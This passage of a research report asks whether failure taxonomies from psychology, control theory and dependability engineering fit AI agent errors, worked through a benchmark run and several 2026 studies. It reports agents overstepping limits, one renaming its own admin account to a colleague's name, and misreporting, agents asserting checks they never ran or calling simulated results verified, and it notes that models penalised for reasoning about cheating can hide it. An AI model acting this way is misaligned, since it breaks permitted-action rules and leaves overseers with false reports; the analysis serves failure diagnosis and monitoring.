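# Whether failure taxonomies from cognitive science, control theory and software reliability fit AI agent errors

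## What it means for a failure taxonomy to fit

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories for the ways something can go wrong, with rules for assigning each case to a category. Psychologists, safety engineers and computer scientists built many of these taxonomies for human operators, machinery and computers long before language models existed. Researchers now apply several of them to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Whether the categories fit agents depends on what an agent is and what people want the categories for.

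### Agents, trajectories and specifications

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model reads text, and sometimes images, and writes text. The harness is ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model writes and ends the run. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), treats any test of "an agent" as a test of both parts working together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the software "scaffolding", while OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses "harness" for the full contract around the model, including instructions. Below, "harness" means only the software.

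The division matters because either part can fail. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding never passed on all the terminal's error messages. Anyone who read only the model's output would probably attribute the failure to bad reasoning.

A run is a loop. In OpenHands, the open-source harness that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, used for most of their tests of agents on office work, the model receives the history so far and the latest observation, then writes its next action: a shell command, some Python code or a browser operation such as a click. The harness executes the action and returns the result as the next observation. The trajectory is the full record of one run, in order. It includes any reasoning trace, meaning the text a model writes before it acts, which may not reflect what actually produced the action.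 Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the trajectory as

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T

where x_t is the state of the agent and its environment at step t, a_t is an action and o_{t+1} is the observed result. A log normally holds the actions and observations but only part of each state, so an analyst has to infer some of what was wrong and when it became wrong.

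A run counts as a failure only relative to a specification, which states what the agent was supposed to do and what it was allowed to do. Wang and colleagues define a specification as S = (G, I, 𝒜, B), where G is a condition on the final state x_T, I is a set of conditions that must hold along the way, 𝒜 is the set of permitted actions and B is the budget. An agent completes its task if x_T satisfies G. Complying with policy also requires that every action a_t belong to 𝒜 and that the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. A specification may also let the agent stop safely before completing the task, by declining it or handing it to a person.

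A failure is a departure from the specification S, so if S is flawed, a run can count as a failure even when the agent did nothing wrong. Anthropic describes a simulated airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the user a better result than the test allowed for, but the run was marked as a failure. In Terminal-Bench, a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests looked for it at a specific path, so an agent could follow every instruction and still fail. Sorting such runs by type of agent failure would be a waste of effort. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the subject should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. They have to agree on that before they can agree on categories.

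### Three traditions

The cognitive tradition comes from psychologists who studied practised workers such as train drivers, nurses and control-room operators. James Reason, a British psychologist, sorted errors by the mental process that had gone wrong, distinguishing slips, lapses and mistakes. The classification was meant to help an organisation decide what to change about the work, because the workers' minds would not change much. Aviation investigators use a descendant, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which extends the search for causes from the person at the controls to supervisors and the organisation.

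Safety engineers built the control-theory tradition for physical systems whose failures can kill people. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, later described accidents as failures of control. In her account, a controller can issue a command that is dangerous in the circumstances even when every component works as designed. Engineers use both methods mainly before anything has gone wrong, to choose safeguards and design constraints.

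The software-reliability tradition began with computers that had to keep running while their parts broke. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined redundancy, error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system. Specialists in real-time computing and in security kept using the same words in different senses, and Jean-Claude Laprie led the work on a common vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard form of that vocabulary. It helps engineers decide whether to put their effort into preventing, tolerating, removing or forecasting faults. Statisticians also developed models of how often a program fails, which help managers decide whether it is ready for release.

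These purposes differ enough that no scheme could be best in general. As Reason (2008) writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, "Different taxonomies serve different purposes." In Reason's account, an error has four elements (the intention, the action, the outcome and the context), and a classification should be based on whichever has the most interest or practical use. For example, a railway could sort cases of trains passing a red signal by driver, to find careless drivers. British studies that looked at the signals found that a small number of them accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests that those signals are badly placed or hard to see. Both ways of sorting are accurate, but the railway needs the second to identify which signals to move.

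### Four tests of fit

"Fit" therefore has to be broken into parts that someone can check: coverage, agreement, guidance and assumptions.

Coverage means that every failure has a place in the scheme. Gaps are easy to miss because coders tend to put an awkward case in the nearest category. Wang and colleagues scanned Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which human labels name the agent responsible for each failure. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labelers had no option to blame the harness, and in 21 cases they blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. An "other" category would nominally give any scheme full coverage, so it helps to check how many failures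 end up there.

Agreement means that independent coders choose the same place for the same case. Raw percentages flatter a scheme with few categories, since coders will often coincide by luck. The usual correction is kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two coders match on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.6. This value applies only to the coders and cases it was measured on. MAST, a list of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems, has a widely quoted κ of 0.88. Wang and colleagues point out that three annotators obtained that value on 15 traces, whereas a language model labelled the 1,642 traces in the published dataset.

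A category gives guidance if knowing it narrows down the remedy. "Incorrect verification", one of the MAST modes, does little to narrow it down, because it can mean that a checker approved an invented fact, repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, or correctly verified an answer to the wrong question. The first calls for a rule about sources and the last for a check on the task itself. Wang and colleagues found all three under this label, though a language model did their coding and they have no human agreement figure for it.

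The last test is whether agents meet the assumptions behind a category. The first question in Reason's intention-based scheme is whether there was a prior intention to act. An investigator can ask a train driver that. With an agent, the nearest evidence is the reasoning trace, but Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Some of the conditions that Reason says make errors more likely, such as fatigue, heat and noise, have no obvious counterpart in an agent. The software tradition also makes assumptions, such as that a program retries a request by sending the same one again, which lets the receiving service recognise the duplicate by its key. When an agent retries, its model writes the request again, and the second version may not match the first.

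The tests conflict with one another. A scheme with the single category "failure" covers every error and produces perfect agreement, but it gives no guidance. Finer categories can improve guidance, but each new boundary gives coders something else to disagree about. For example, coders can usually agree that a required step is missing, but Reason notes that the omission could have arisen when the person formed the plan, stored the intention, carried out the sequence or checked progress. Those origins call for different remedies, and coders need evidence beyond the missing step to tell them apart.

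Ezell and colleagues clearly favor guidance. They separate causes in the system from causes in its context, but concede that some causes are hard to place. An agent's reward function, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of the task. They advise filing such a cause wherever it best helps an analyst find a fix, or in both places. That seems right for an investigator explaining one incident, but it is poor advice for anyone measuring how common each cause is, because the totals would depend on which fixes the coders had in mind.

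A taxonomy can also be useful when its assumptions don't hold for agents. Suppose an agent loses an instruction because the harness trimmed old text from the model's input, and an analyst calls this a memory lapse. The psychology behind the term is wrong for this case, but the remedy it suggests, a written checklist that stays in the model's input, might still work. However, the research on when people forget would not apply to the agent.

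### Two meanings of "error"

The traditions also define "error" differently. In psychology, an error is something a person does that departs from what they intended or from a sound route to the goal. In dependability theory, an error is a deviation in a system's state. A fault causes the error, and a failure follows if the system's service then departs from its specification.

In one of Reason's medical examples, a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. For a psychologist, the error is the act of writing, which is over in a second, while for a dependability engineer who treats the ward as a system, it is the wrong number in the record, which can stay there for days until a pharmacist corrects it or a patient receives ten times the intended dose.

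From here on, "error state" means a wrong internal state of the system, which engineers call an "error", and "error" alone has its everyday sense. A "fault" is the cause of an error state, and a "failure" is a result or behavior that departs from the specification.

### The case of the renamed account

This report applies all the schemes to the same run. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues that simulates a small software company with its own code host, file storage, task tracker and chat server. Language models play the agent's coworkers, each with a name, a role and a set of responsibilities. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the run from its released log of 201 events. The model was Amazon's Nova Pro, which is far behind the agents of late 2026, so the run is a useful example to classify but doesn't show what agents can do now.

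The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, using the company chat. It then had to clone the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. The events that went wrong, in order, were these:

1. With its second browser action the agent opened the user administration page.
2. Seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner".
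3. The user directory now listed two people called Alex Turner. The agent carried on.
4. It guessed an address for the repository and another for a wiki page, then ran two web searches. None of this worked.
5. It opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".
6. The message header showed the actual recipient. The agent did not correct the message or write to anyone else.
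7. It answered every prompt to continue by stating that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did so 81 times, and no rule in the harness cut the wait short.
8. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had cloned nothing, started no server and never declared itself finished, and the account still carried the false name.

Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent itself.

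The published accounts differ on what happened. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that could not find the right person to ask and so renamed another user, and they classify the episode under the heading "Deceiving oneself". The log shows that the agent renamed its own account. The agent was on the administration page by its second browser action, so it had little opportunity to search for the person and fail first, and the duplicate entry in the directory implies that it could have found the real Alex Turner. The order of events does not obviously support the motive implied by the heading.

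Analysts also have to reconstruct part of the specification. A task in TheAgentCompany consists of a description in English, a list of scored checkpoints, programs that check them, and code to set up and close the environment. It doesn't include a list of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues put changes to the user directory outside 𝒜, and few employers would disagree. But the chat server accepted the change from an administrator's account, and the analysts had to supply the rule that the agent broke.

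## Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers explain a failure by tracing it back through a system's internal states to a cause, but they first have to draw the system's boundary. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues defined a system as whatever lies inside that boundary, and its service as its behavior as users outside perceive it. They defined a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error state, so someone always has to judge what the fault was.

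### From fault to failure

Suppose a payroll program has a wrong line in its leap-year routine. The fault is dormant until someone runs the payroll on 29 February. That input activates it, and the program now holds a wrong date, which is an error state. Further computation turns the wrong date into a wrong number of days worked and then into a wrong salary. When the program sends the salary to the bank, the payroll service has failed. For the bank, the wrong payment instruction is a fault from outside, and the sequence can start again:

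fault → error state → failure → fault → …

The chain can continue because every component is itself a system. If component B relies on component A, a failure of A is an external fault for B. An external fault can usually do harm only if there is a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that makes the harm possible. Many error states never cause a failure, because the program may overwrite the wrong value or never use it, or a redundant component may supply the right one.

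Messages between agents fit this scheme well. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that injected faults into the communication between language-model agents. Of the 15,882 faults, 89.4% affected the wider system and 80.2% ended in task failure, so some spread without causing the task to fail. Wang and colleagues, who summarize the same experiments, add that teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of tasks under message faults, against about 3% for teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy, because the flat structure gave information a redundant path.

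The chain fits just as easily at the boundary between an agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) covers faults in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It borrows two classes of failure from the 2004 taxonomy: timing failures, where a result comes late or never, and content failures, where the result arrives but is wrong or unusable. A tool failure of either kind is an external fault for the agent. The experiments leave out faults inside the model, which are much harder to fit into the chain.

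### The renamed account as a chain

In the renamed-account run, Wang and colleagues place the origin at the agent's choice to alter the user directory instead of searching it. With the boundary drawn around the agent, that choice is the hypothesized fault. The renaming was already a failure because it broke the rule about permitted actions, even though the agent could still have finished the task.

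The same act was an external fault for the chat server. The server accepted it because the agent had an administrator's login, which can reasonably be called a vulnerability. The resulting error state, a directory with two people called Alex Turner, remained after the run ended.

A separate error state then formed in the agent's own history. After the message to Mike Chen, the agent wrote everything on the assumption that Alex had received the question. The message header showed that Alex had not, but no check compared the header with what the agent wrote. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error state latent, and this one stayed latent for 81 turns. For the employer, the run ended in what they call a halt failure, in which users can no longer perceive any change in the service.

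It is not clear that the renaming caused the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues put both in one chain, and their record format marks every link as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized. The log shows the order of the events, but an agent that had never touched the directory might also have written to the wrong person. Finding out would require rerunning the task many times with the renaming blocked. If the two are independent, preventing the renaming would not prevent the endless wait. Wang and colleagues suggest controls that cover both possibilities: a rule against writing to the directory, a check of each message's recipient, and a limit on identical waiting turns, after which the agent must ask for help.

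Avižienis and colleagues also classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two classes. That would allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. The table applies the viewpoints to the renaming and to whatever inside the model produced it.

| Viewpoint | Classes | The renaming, as a fault for the chat server | The flaw in the model, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | development / use | use | development |
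| Boundary | internal / external | external | internal |
| Cause | natural / human-made | unclear | human-made, through training |
| Dimension | hardware / software | software | software |
| Objective | malicious / non-malicious | non-malicious, as far as the log shows | non-malicious |
| Intent | deliberate / non-deliberate | unclear | non-deliberate |
| Capability | accidental / incompetent | unclear | unclear |
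| Persistence | permanent / transient | transient, though its effect lasted | permanent |

The viewpoints concerned with time and place apply easily to agents, but those designed for people are harder to apply. A human-made fault results from a human action and a natural fault involves no human participation, and neither category describes a model's choice very well. Intent depends on whether the actor was aware of what it was doing. Avižienis and colleagues expect that separating accident from incompetence will take a board of inquiry or a court, which would compare the person with a professional standard. There is no agreed standard of that kind for a model editing a user directory.

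### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues built records of this kind for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a corpus of 184 runs on web-research and general question-answering tasks. They include 29 runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, and 59 of CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question. The other 7 came from the human-labelled part of the dataset behind MAST. The sample isn't random, because the researchers left out seven traces longer than 200,000 characters and stopped when their budget ran out, but its Who&When runs match the full corpus in length.

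A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did the annotation. A fresh instance read each trajectory in full and filled in 38 fields under a written protocol of about four pages. It had to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, cite the step where that fault entered, and follow the error state from there to the visible symptom. A pilot on 20 traces turned up 14 points where the vocabulary didn't fit the runs, and the researchers revised the protocol before continuing. A short decision tree assigned each origin to a kind:

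| Kind of origin | What it means | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | a wrong choice despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | an agent asserted a fact, result or check it never had | 25 | 26% |
| Integration | an agent misread or dropped an observation in its input | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | a fault in a handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | a fault in a tool or its connection | 7 | 7% |
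| Specification | the brief was defective from the start | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | a fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

These shares are the least reliable numbers in the study. The study reports no figure for human coder agreement, and none for agreement between models because only one instance annotated each run. Wang and colleagues call the kind labels the hardest part of the protocol and expect that a human check might change some of them. The shares also depend on which systems are in the sample. Fabrication was the origin in 39% of the CaptainAgent runs but 7% of the Magentic-One runs, so a different mix would have changed the ranking.

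The timing results have some outside support. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The annotating model did not use these labels. The origin the model marked was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of supposed facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. It was later in 11 runs, and in most of those the humans had marked a real error that the agents later repaired.

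In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the wrong belief or action before the failure became visible. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. However, the annotating model already had the information that each run had failed, and contradictions are easier to spot in hindsight.

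An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response in the sample fully removed the error state. The protocol almost guarantees this result, because it selects faults whose consequences reached the final failure and so excludes any that the agents fully repaired. The description of the incomplete repairs is more informative. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief behind the old plan, so the same loop returned in a different form.

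This also limits rollback, a standard fault-tolerance technique that returns a system to a saved earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have met it again. Avižienis and colleagues similarly wrote that in ordinary software, rollback works for design faults that are hard to reproduce, while reproducible ones call for a separately designed second version. Even the count of 35 runs is probably too high, because someone or something must first detect the problem and determine how far back to go, and the model must then choose differently.

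An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have addressed 74% of the failures, and a statement of the task's scope, fixed at the start, would have addressed 67%. These figures are also judgments, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with the controls in place.

Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 raw Who&When trajectories to count the content-filter crashes described earlier, so this result doesn't depend on the annotating model. The crashes ended 45% of all Magentic-One runs and none of the CaptainAgent runs, and after nearly all of them the harness supplied the final answer. The fault-error-failure chain handles this case better than labels that identify a responsible agent, because an outside service's failure can be a fault for the harness even when no agent made a mistake.

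The same records show how vague the MAST label "incorrect verification" is. It applied to 44 runs, of which 16 began with wrong decisions, 16 with fabrications, 6 with corrupted handoffs, 4 with misread observations and 2 with defective briefs. Some of this spread is expected, because each run received an average of 2.9 symptom labels but only one primary origin, and the same model assigned both.

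### Early errors, late symptoms

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied the delay between cause and symptom on a larger scale and with people making the final decisions. They collected runs of seven models from 2025 in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and kept 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones after filtering. They marked three points in each failed run: the "decisive error" that determined the outcome, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In the chain's vocabulary, the decisive error is a fault, or the act that introduces one.

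The median decisive error came at step 7 of runs with a median length of 27 steps. Half of the failed runs were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output as success and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The error state stayed latent for 21 steps, until the version-control program reported at step 23 that it wasn't in a repository.

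Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement (κ) was 0.83 for root causes and at least 0.94 for the three time points. This is much better evidence than Wang and colleagues have, although both reviewers worked from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

Successful runs provide a comparison that the 95-run study lacks. Of these runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, which is consistent with the chain. Visible warning signs were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but in 92% of successful runs the agent reacted to at least one sign while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The unused evidence that Wang and colleagues found is therefore probably not just an artifact of hindsight.

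Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of decisive errors to the agent's misuse of information that it had or could easily have checked. Another 32.8% came from missing knowledge or ability, and 9.4% from the environment or other causes. The last share is surely too low for all runs, because before the analysis the researchers excluded 1,197 runs that had ended abnormally, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems.

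### A specification to fail against

The chain ends in a failure, and identifying a failure requires a standard of correct service. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for, so a service can comply with its written specification and still fail. Such a failure reveals a fault in the specification. They acknowledge that people may recognize it only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

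With agents, a missing specification also makes failures harder to detect during a run. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first part of a run without the outcome and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The monitor caught 18.2% of the cases when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the core requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. For environment problems, it rose only from 38% to 42%, since a blocked command looks wrong whatever the task is. A monitor in an ordinary control system also needs a specification, but engineers can usually give it a fixed set of limits, whereas an agent's requirements change with every task.

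The boundary also affects which specification applies. In 10 of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager passed its group a garbled question or a different one. An agent in the group could correctly answer the question it received and still contribute to a failure. The chain can represent this by treating the manager's failure as a fault for the group, but only if the analyst has both the original question and the one the group received.

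### A fault that someone can point to

In the payroll example, a programmer can find the wrong line, change it and confirm that the failure has gone. But the largest class in the 95-run study is the "decision" origin, defined as a wrong choice despite adequate information, so the trajectory contains no earlier defect to find. Any defect must lie in the model, and nobody can currently identify the weights that made an agent rename its account.

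Researchers can identify a fault when they introduced it themselves. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that flipped random bits in models' weights during 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered using some extra resources, but a few flips led to meaningful errors amid otherwise normal behavior. A flipped bit is a fault in the classical sense because it has a location, a time and a repair. When a model chooses badly with its weights exactly as the developers released them, there is no flipped bit to locate or repair.

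Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, argue that traditional debugging doesn't transfer to agents because it relies on logical analysis of code, while agent failures involve both code and a model's reasoning. Asking a language model directly for the diagnosis also works poorly. GPT-5.1, the best model they tried, was correct 18.15% of the time on their failure-attribution data. Their system converts the trajectory into a graph of reasoning and action steps, then checks it for particular kinds of violation. On the Magentic-One part of Who&When, it located the labelled step in 22% to 34% of runs.

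Part of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about which fault to identify. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that led to the failure. Bi and colleagues choose the fault whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, and warn that the agent may have repaired the first anomaly. The Who&When labels mark the step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. If a plan contains a false assumption at step 2 and the agent acts on it at step 9, either step is a defensible answer, and a low accuracy score may partly reflect this disagreement.

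The 2004 definitions allow the division of a system into components to stop wherever the internal structure "cannot be discerned, or is not of interest", so an analyst can treat the model as a single component. Its wrong decision is then a component failure, which is a fault for the agent as a whole, and the chain is complete again. This is good enough for designing safeguards around the model, since a permission rule or a recipient check doesn't depend on why the model chose badly. It's less useful to the model's developers, because the analysis stops just before the cause they have to remove.

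### Memory that is intact and false

Engineers protect stored data with checksums and similar codes, which detect changes made after the system wrote the data. An agent's memory can pass such a check and still be false. The classical definition of an error state covers this case, since a wrong dose in a patient's record is an error state even if it is stored exactly as the physician entered it. However, many of the standard methods for finding error states work by detecting changes to the data.

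A second case from Wang and colleagues shows how false memory can arise. HyperAgent, a system with separate agents for planning, navigating, editing and executing, was repairing a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib that blocked input to other controls. The executor ran a test script that opened an interactive window, so the only output was a message about fonts. It noted that a person would have to operate the plot by hand, but reported that the issue "has been resolved" and added that the output was "just an example". The planner recorded the repair as tested and ended the task. It had received the full report but lost the qualification when interpreting it. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues would tie every claim that something was "tested" to an execution record that the planner reads itself.

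They describe this as one of three changes that classical fault tolerance needs for agents. In their account, an agent's state is partly defined by its meaning, so whether the state is correct depends on where an item came from as well as on whether it is undamaged.

As mentioned for retries, the model also writes each request from scratch, so a key computed from the original may no longer match. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark in which leading models duplicated a pending or redelivered write in 56% to 74% of episodes. In the same work, a key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, so the classical remedy still prevents most duplicates when the system applies it consistently.

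The remaining change is that an agent's actions take effect in services it does not control. If an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores an earlier state, the payment stands, and the agent may pay again. Database engineers know this problem from transactions that span several systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It is worse for agents because their frameworks often don't record which actions have already taken effect. The 95 runs can't show how often this matters, since in 92 of them no action touched a shared or third-party system.

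All three changes concern techniques for tolerating faults and leave the chain's definitions intact, so the missing fault inside the model remains the more serious problem for the theory.

### Harm without a fault

Car engineers had already met a version of that problem. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, they look for hazards caused by malfunctions and assume that a system is safe if it works as intended. Automated driving made that assumption hard to defend. For example, an emergency-braking system may miss a pedestrian in low sun even though its hardware and software work exactly as designed.

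The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) responded with a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that come from a "functional insufficiency". This can be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers did not adequately state what the system should do, or a performance insufficiency, where the system isn't capable enough in some conditions. The introduction singles out functions that use machine learning. It also acknowledges that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they call for different measures, such as restricting the function, handing control back to the driver, or testing many more driving scenarios.

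The category suits some agent failures better than "fault" does. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested a language model as a car's controller and counted refusals and very slow replies among the failure modes relevant to hazards. A refusal may be what the developers trained the model to produce and still be dangerous on a road. The sample of 30 is enough to show that such cases occur, but not how common they are. A practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described a related gap in that paper's fault taxonomy, saying that in many failures the output "looks correct but is logically wrong".

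Performance insufficiency may be too broad a category to give much guidance. If it includes every wrong decision, fabrication and misreading by a model, it covers 75 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied and about 91% of the root causes that Zhao and colleagues found. The standard's overview of hazard causes has a single row for the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

In car safety, engineers also have to look for triggering conditions, the specific features of a scenario that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behavior. This requirement keeps the category from becoming a catch-all. Once engineers know that low sun is a triggering condition, for example, they can reproduce the problem, estimate how often drivers will encounter it, and either improve the sensor or restrict the function.

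The same discipline is possible with agents. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. This result identifies a triggering condition and its rate without locating anything in the weights. It also suggests a remedy, which is to check important values against a second source. A model may act differently each time it meets the same situation, so showing that a condition triggers failures requires comparing failure rates over repeated runs. An agent's function is also much broader than a car's, so a search for triggering conditions is less likely to cover most of the important ones.

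Calling the renamed account a functional insufficiency adds little so far. The task arguably had an insufficiency of specification, since it came without a list of permitted actions, and the choice to rename was arguably a performance insufficiency. But one log isn't enough to identify the triggering condition, which might have been the administrator's login, the administration page that the agent opened early, or some feature of the instructions. Rerunning the task with an ordinary login would show how far the misdirected message and the long wait depend on administrator rights, and would also remove the vulnerability.

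## Slips, lapses and mistakes

Dependability theory can trace a failure back to a model's decision, but it explains little about how the decision went wrong, which is where psychologists start. In the early 1980s Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, and James Reason distinguished carrying out a good plan badly from carrying out a bad plan exactly as intended.

The distinction is useful because some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, collected rough detection rates from studies of spreadsheets. People found about 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors and 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, but almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as omissions. If agents' errors behave similarly, a developer could tell from an error's type whether a second look at the output is likely to find it.

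### Reason's three questions

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason classifies an error by asking three questions in order:

1. Was there a prior intention to act? If not, the behavior was involuntary and doesn't count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the error is a slip or a lapse.
3. Did the actions achieve the desired outcome? If they went as planned and still fell short, the error is probably a mistake, because the plan was inadequate.

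A slip is a failure of execution, like the physician's dose of 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory, as in Reason's example of a nurse who gives a dose late. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease makes a mistake, because every action went as intended but the plan was wrong. Reason classifies deliberate rule-breaking separately, as a violation.

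In some slips, a person fails to recognize what they see. A train driver used to a green signal at a certain point may see a red one there as green. About 40% of absent-minded slips are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, in which a familiar routine replaces the intended action. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver normally drove a single-decker on that route and told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus."

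Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had sorted behavior into three levels by how much conscious control it needs, and Reason built on these levels. At the skill level, people run practiced routines with little attention, and their errors are slips and lapses. At the rule level, they recognize a type of situation and apply a stored rule. Mistakes at this level often come from applying a good rule in the wrong situation, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic assumes that a feverish child has flu and misses meningitis. At the knowledge level, people have no rule for the situation and must reason through it, which is slow and highly error-prone.

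### Phenotypes and genotypes

All of these labels refer to causes inside a person's head. In 1993 Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, proposed separating those causes, which he called genotypes, from the observable forms of a wrong action, which he called phenotypes. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists Hollnagel's nine basic phenotypes: starting too early, starting too late, finishing too early, finishing too late, omitting an action, jumping forward, jumping backward, repeating the last action, and inserting an unplanned one. These can combine into larger patterns such as "side tracking", in which a person replaces one part of the plan with another.

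Phenotypes are easier to agree on because a coder needs only the plan and the record of actions. Engineers have therefore used them in software that monitors operators for errors. Reason's categories have been more useful to designers, who want to know which conditions to change. Bolton tries to connect the two by finding the exact point where a person departs from a formal model of the task and what information the person failed to attend to there. The model must specify the correct activities, their order and the conditions for starting and ending each one. Pilots and nurses often have procedures that detailed, but AI agents usually receive a goal and a few instructions.

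### The renamed account, event by event

A coder classifying the errors in the renamed-account run has to assume a good deal, including the plan. The phenotypes below are based on the obvious plan, which was to find Alex Turner in the directory, ask for the address, clone the repository and start the server.

| Event | Phenotype | Likeliest label | Another defensible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the user administration page | intrusion | mistake: it expected to find Alex there | slip: it took a wrong link on the way to the directory |
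| 2. Renames its own account | intrusion | mistake: it planned to create an "Alex Turner" | slip: it typed the name it was looking for into the wrong form |
| 3. Carries on despite the duplicate entry | omission of a check | slip: it missed the duplicate | mistake: it judged the duplicate harmless |
| 4. Guesses addresses and searches the web | side tracking | knowledge-based mistake: it had no method and improvised | rule-based mistake: it applied a familiar address pattern |
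| 5. Writes "Hi Alex" to Mike Chen | intrusion | slip: right message, wrong recipient | mistake: it chose Mike Chen as a substitute, and only the greeting was a slip |
| 6. Leaves the message uncorrected | omission | slip: it missed the header | lapse: it registered the header and then lost track of it |
| 7. States 81 times that it is waiting | repetition | mistake: it followed a plan that couldn't work | lapse: it lost track of the rest of the task |
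| 8. Ends without cloning or starting anything | omission | no new error, only the result of the wait | lapse: it forgot the remaining steps |

The misdirected message is the clearest slip, because the greeting names the intended recipient. Hollnagel's basic list has no entry for the right action on the wrong object, so classifying the event under the phenotype "intrusion" omits the most informative fact about it. The renaming is easier to defend as a mistake than as a slip, because the agent changed both the name and the username. The uncorrected message and the duplicate entry each have two labels that are about equally defensible, and the published account of the log doesn't include enough information to choose between them.

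The choice of label hardly matters for some of these events. For example, a check on each message's recipient would have caught event 5 under either reading. The label matters more for the renaming, because a confirmation page showing the proposed change might have stopped an agent that had typed into the wrong form, but an agent that had planned the renaming would probably have confirmed it.

### Whether an agent has an intention to depart from

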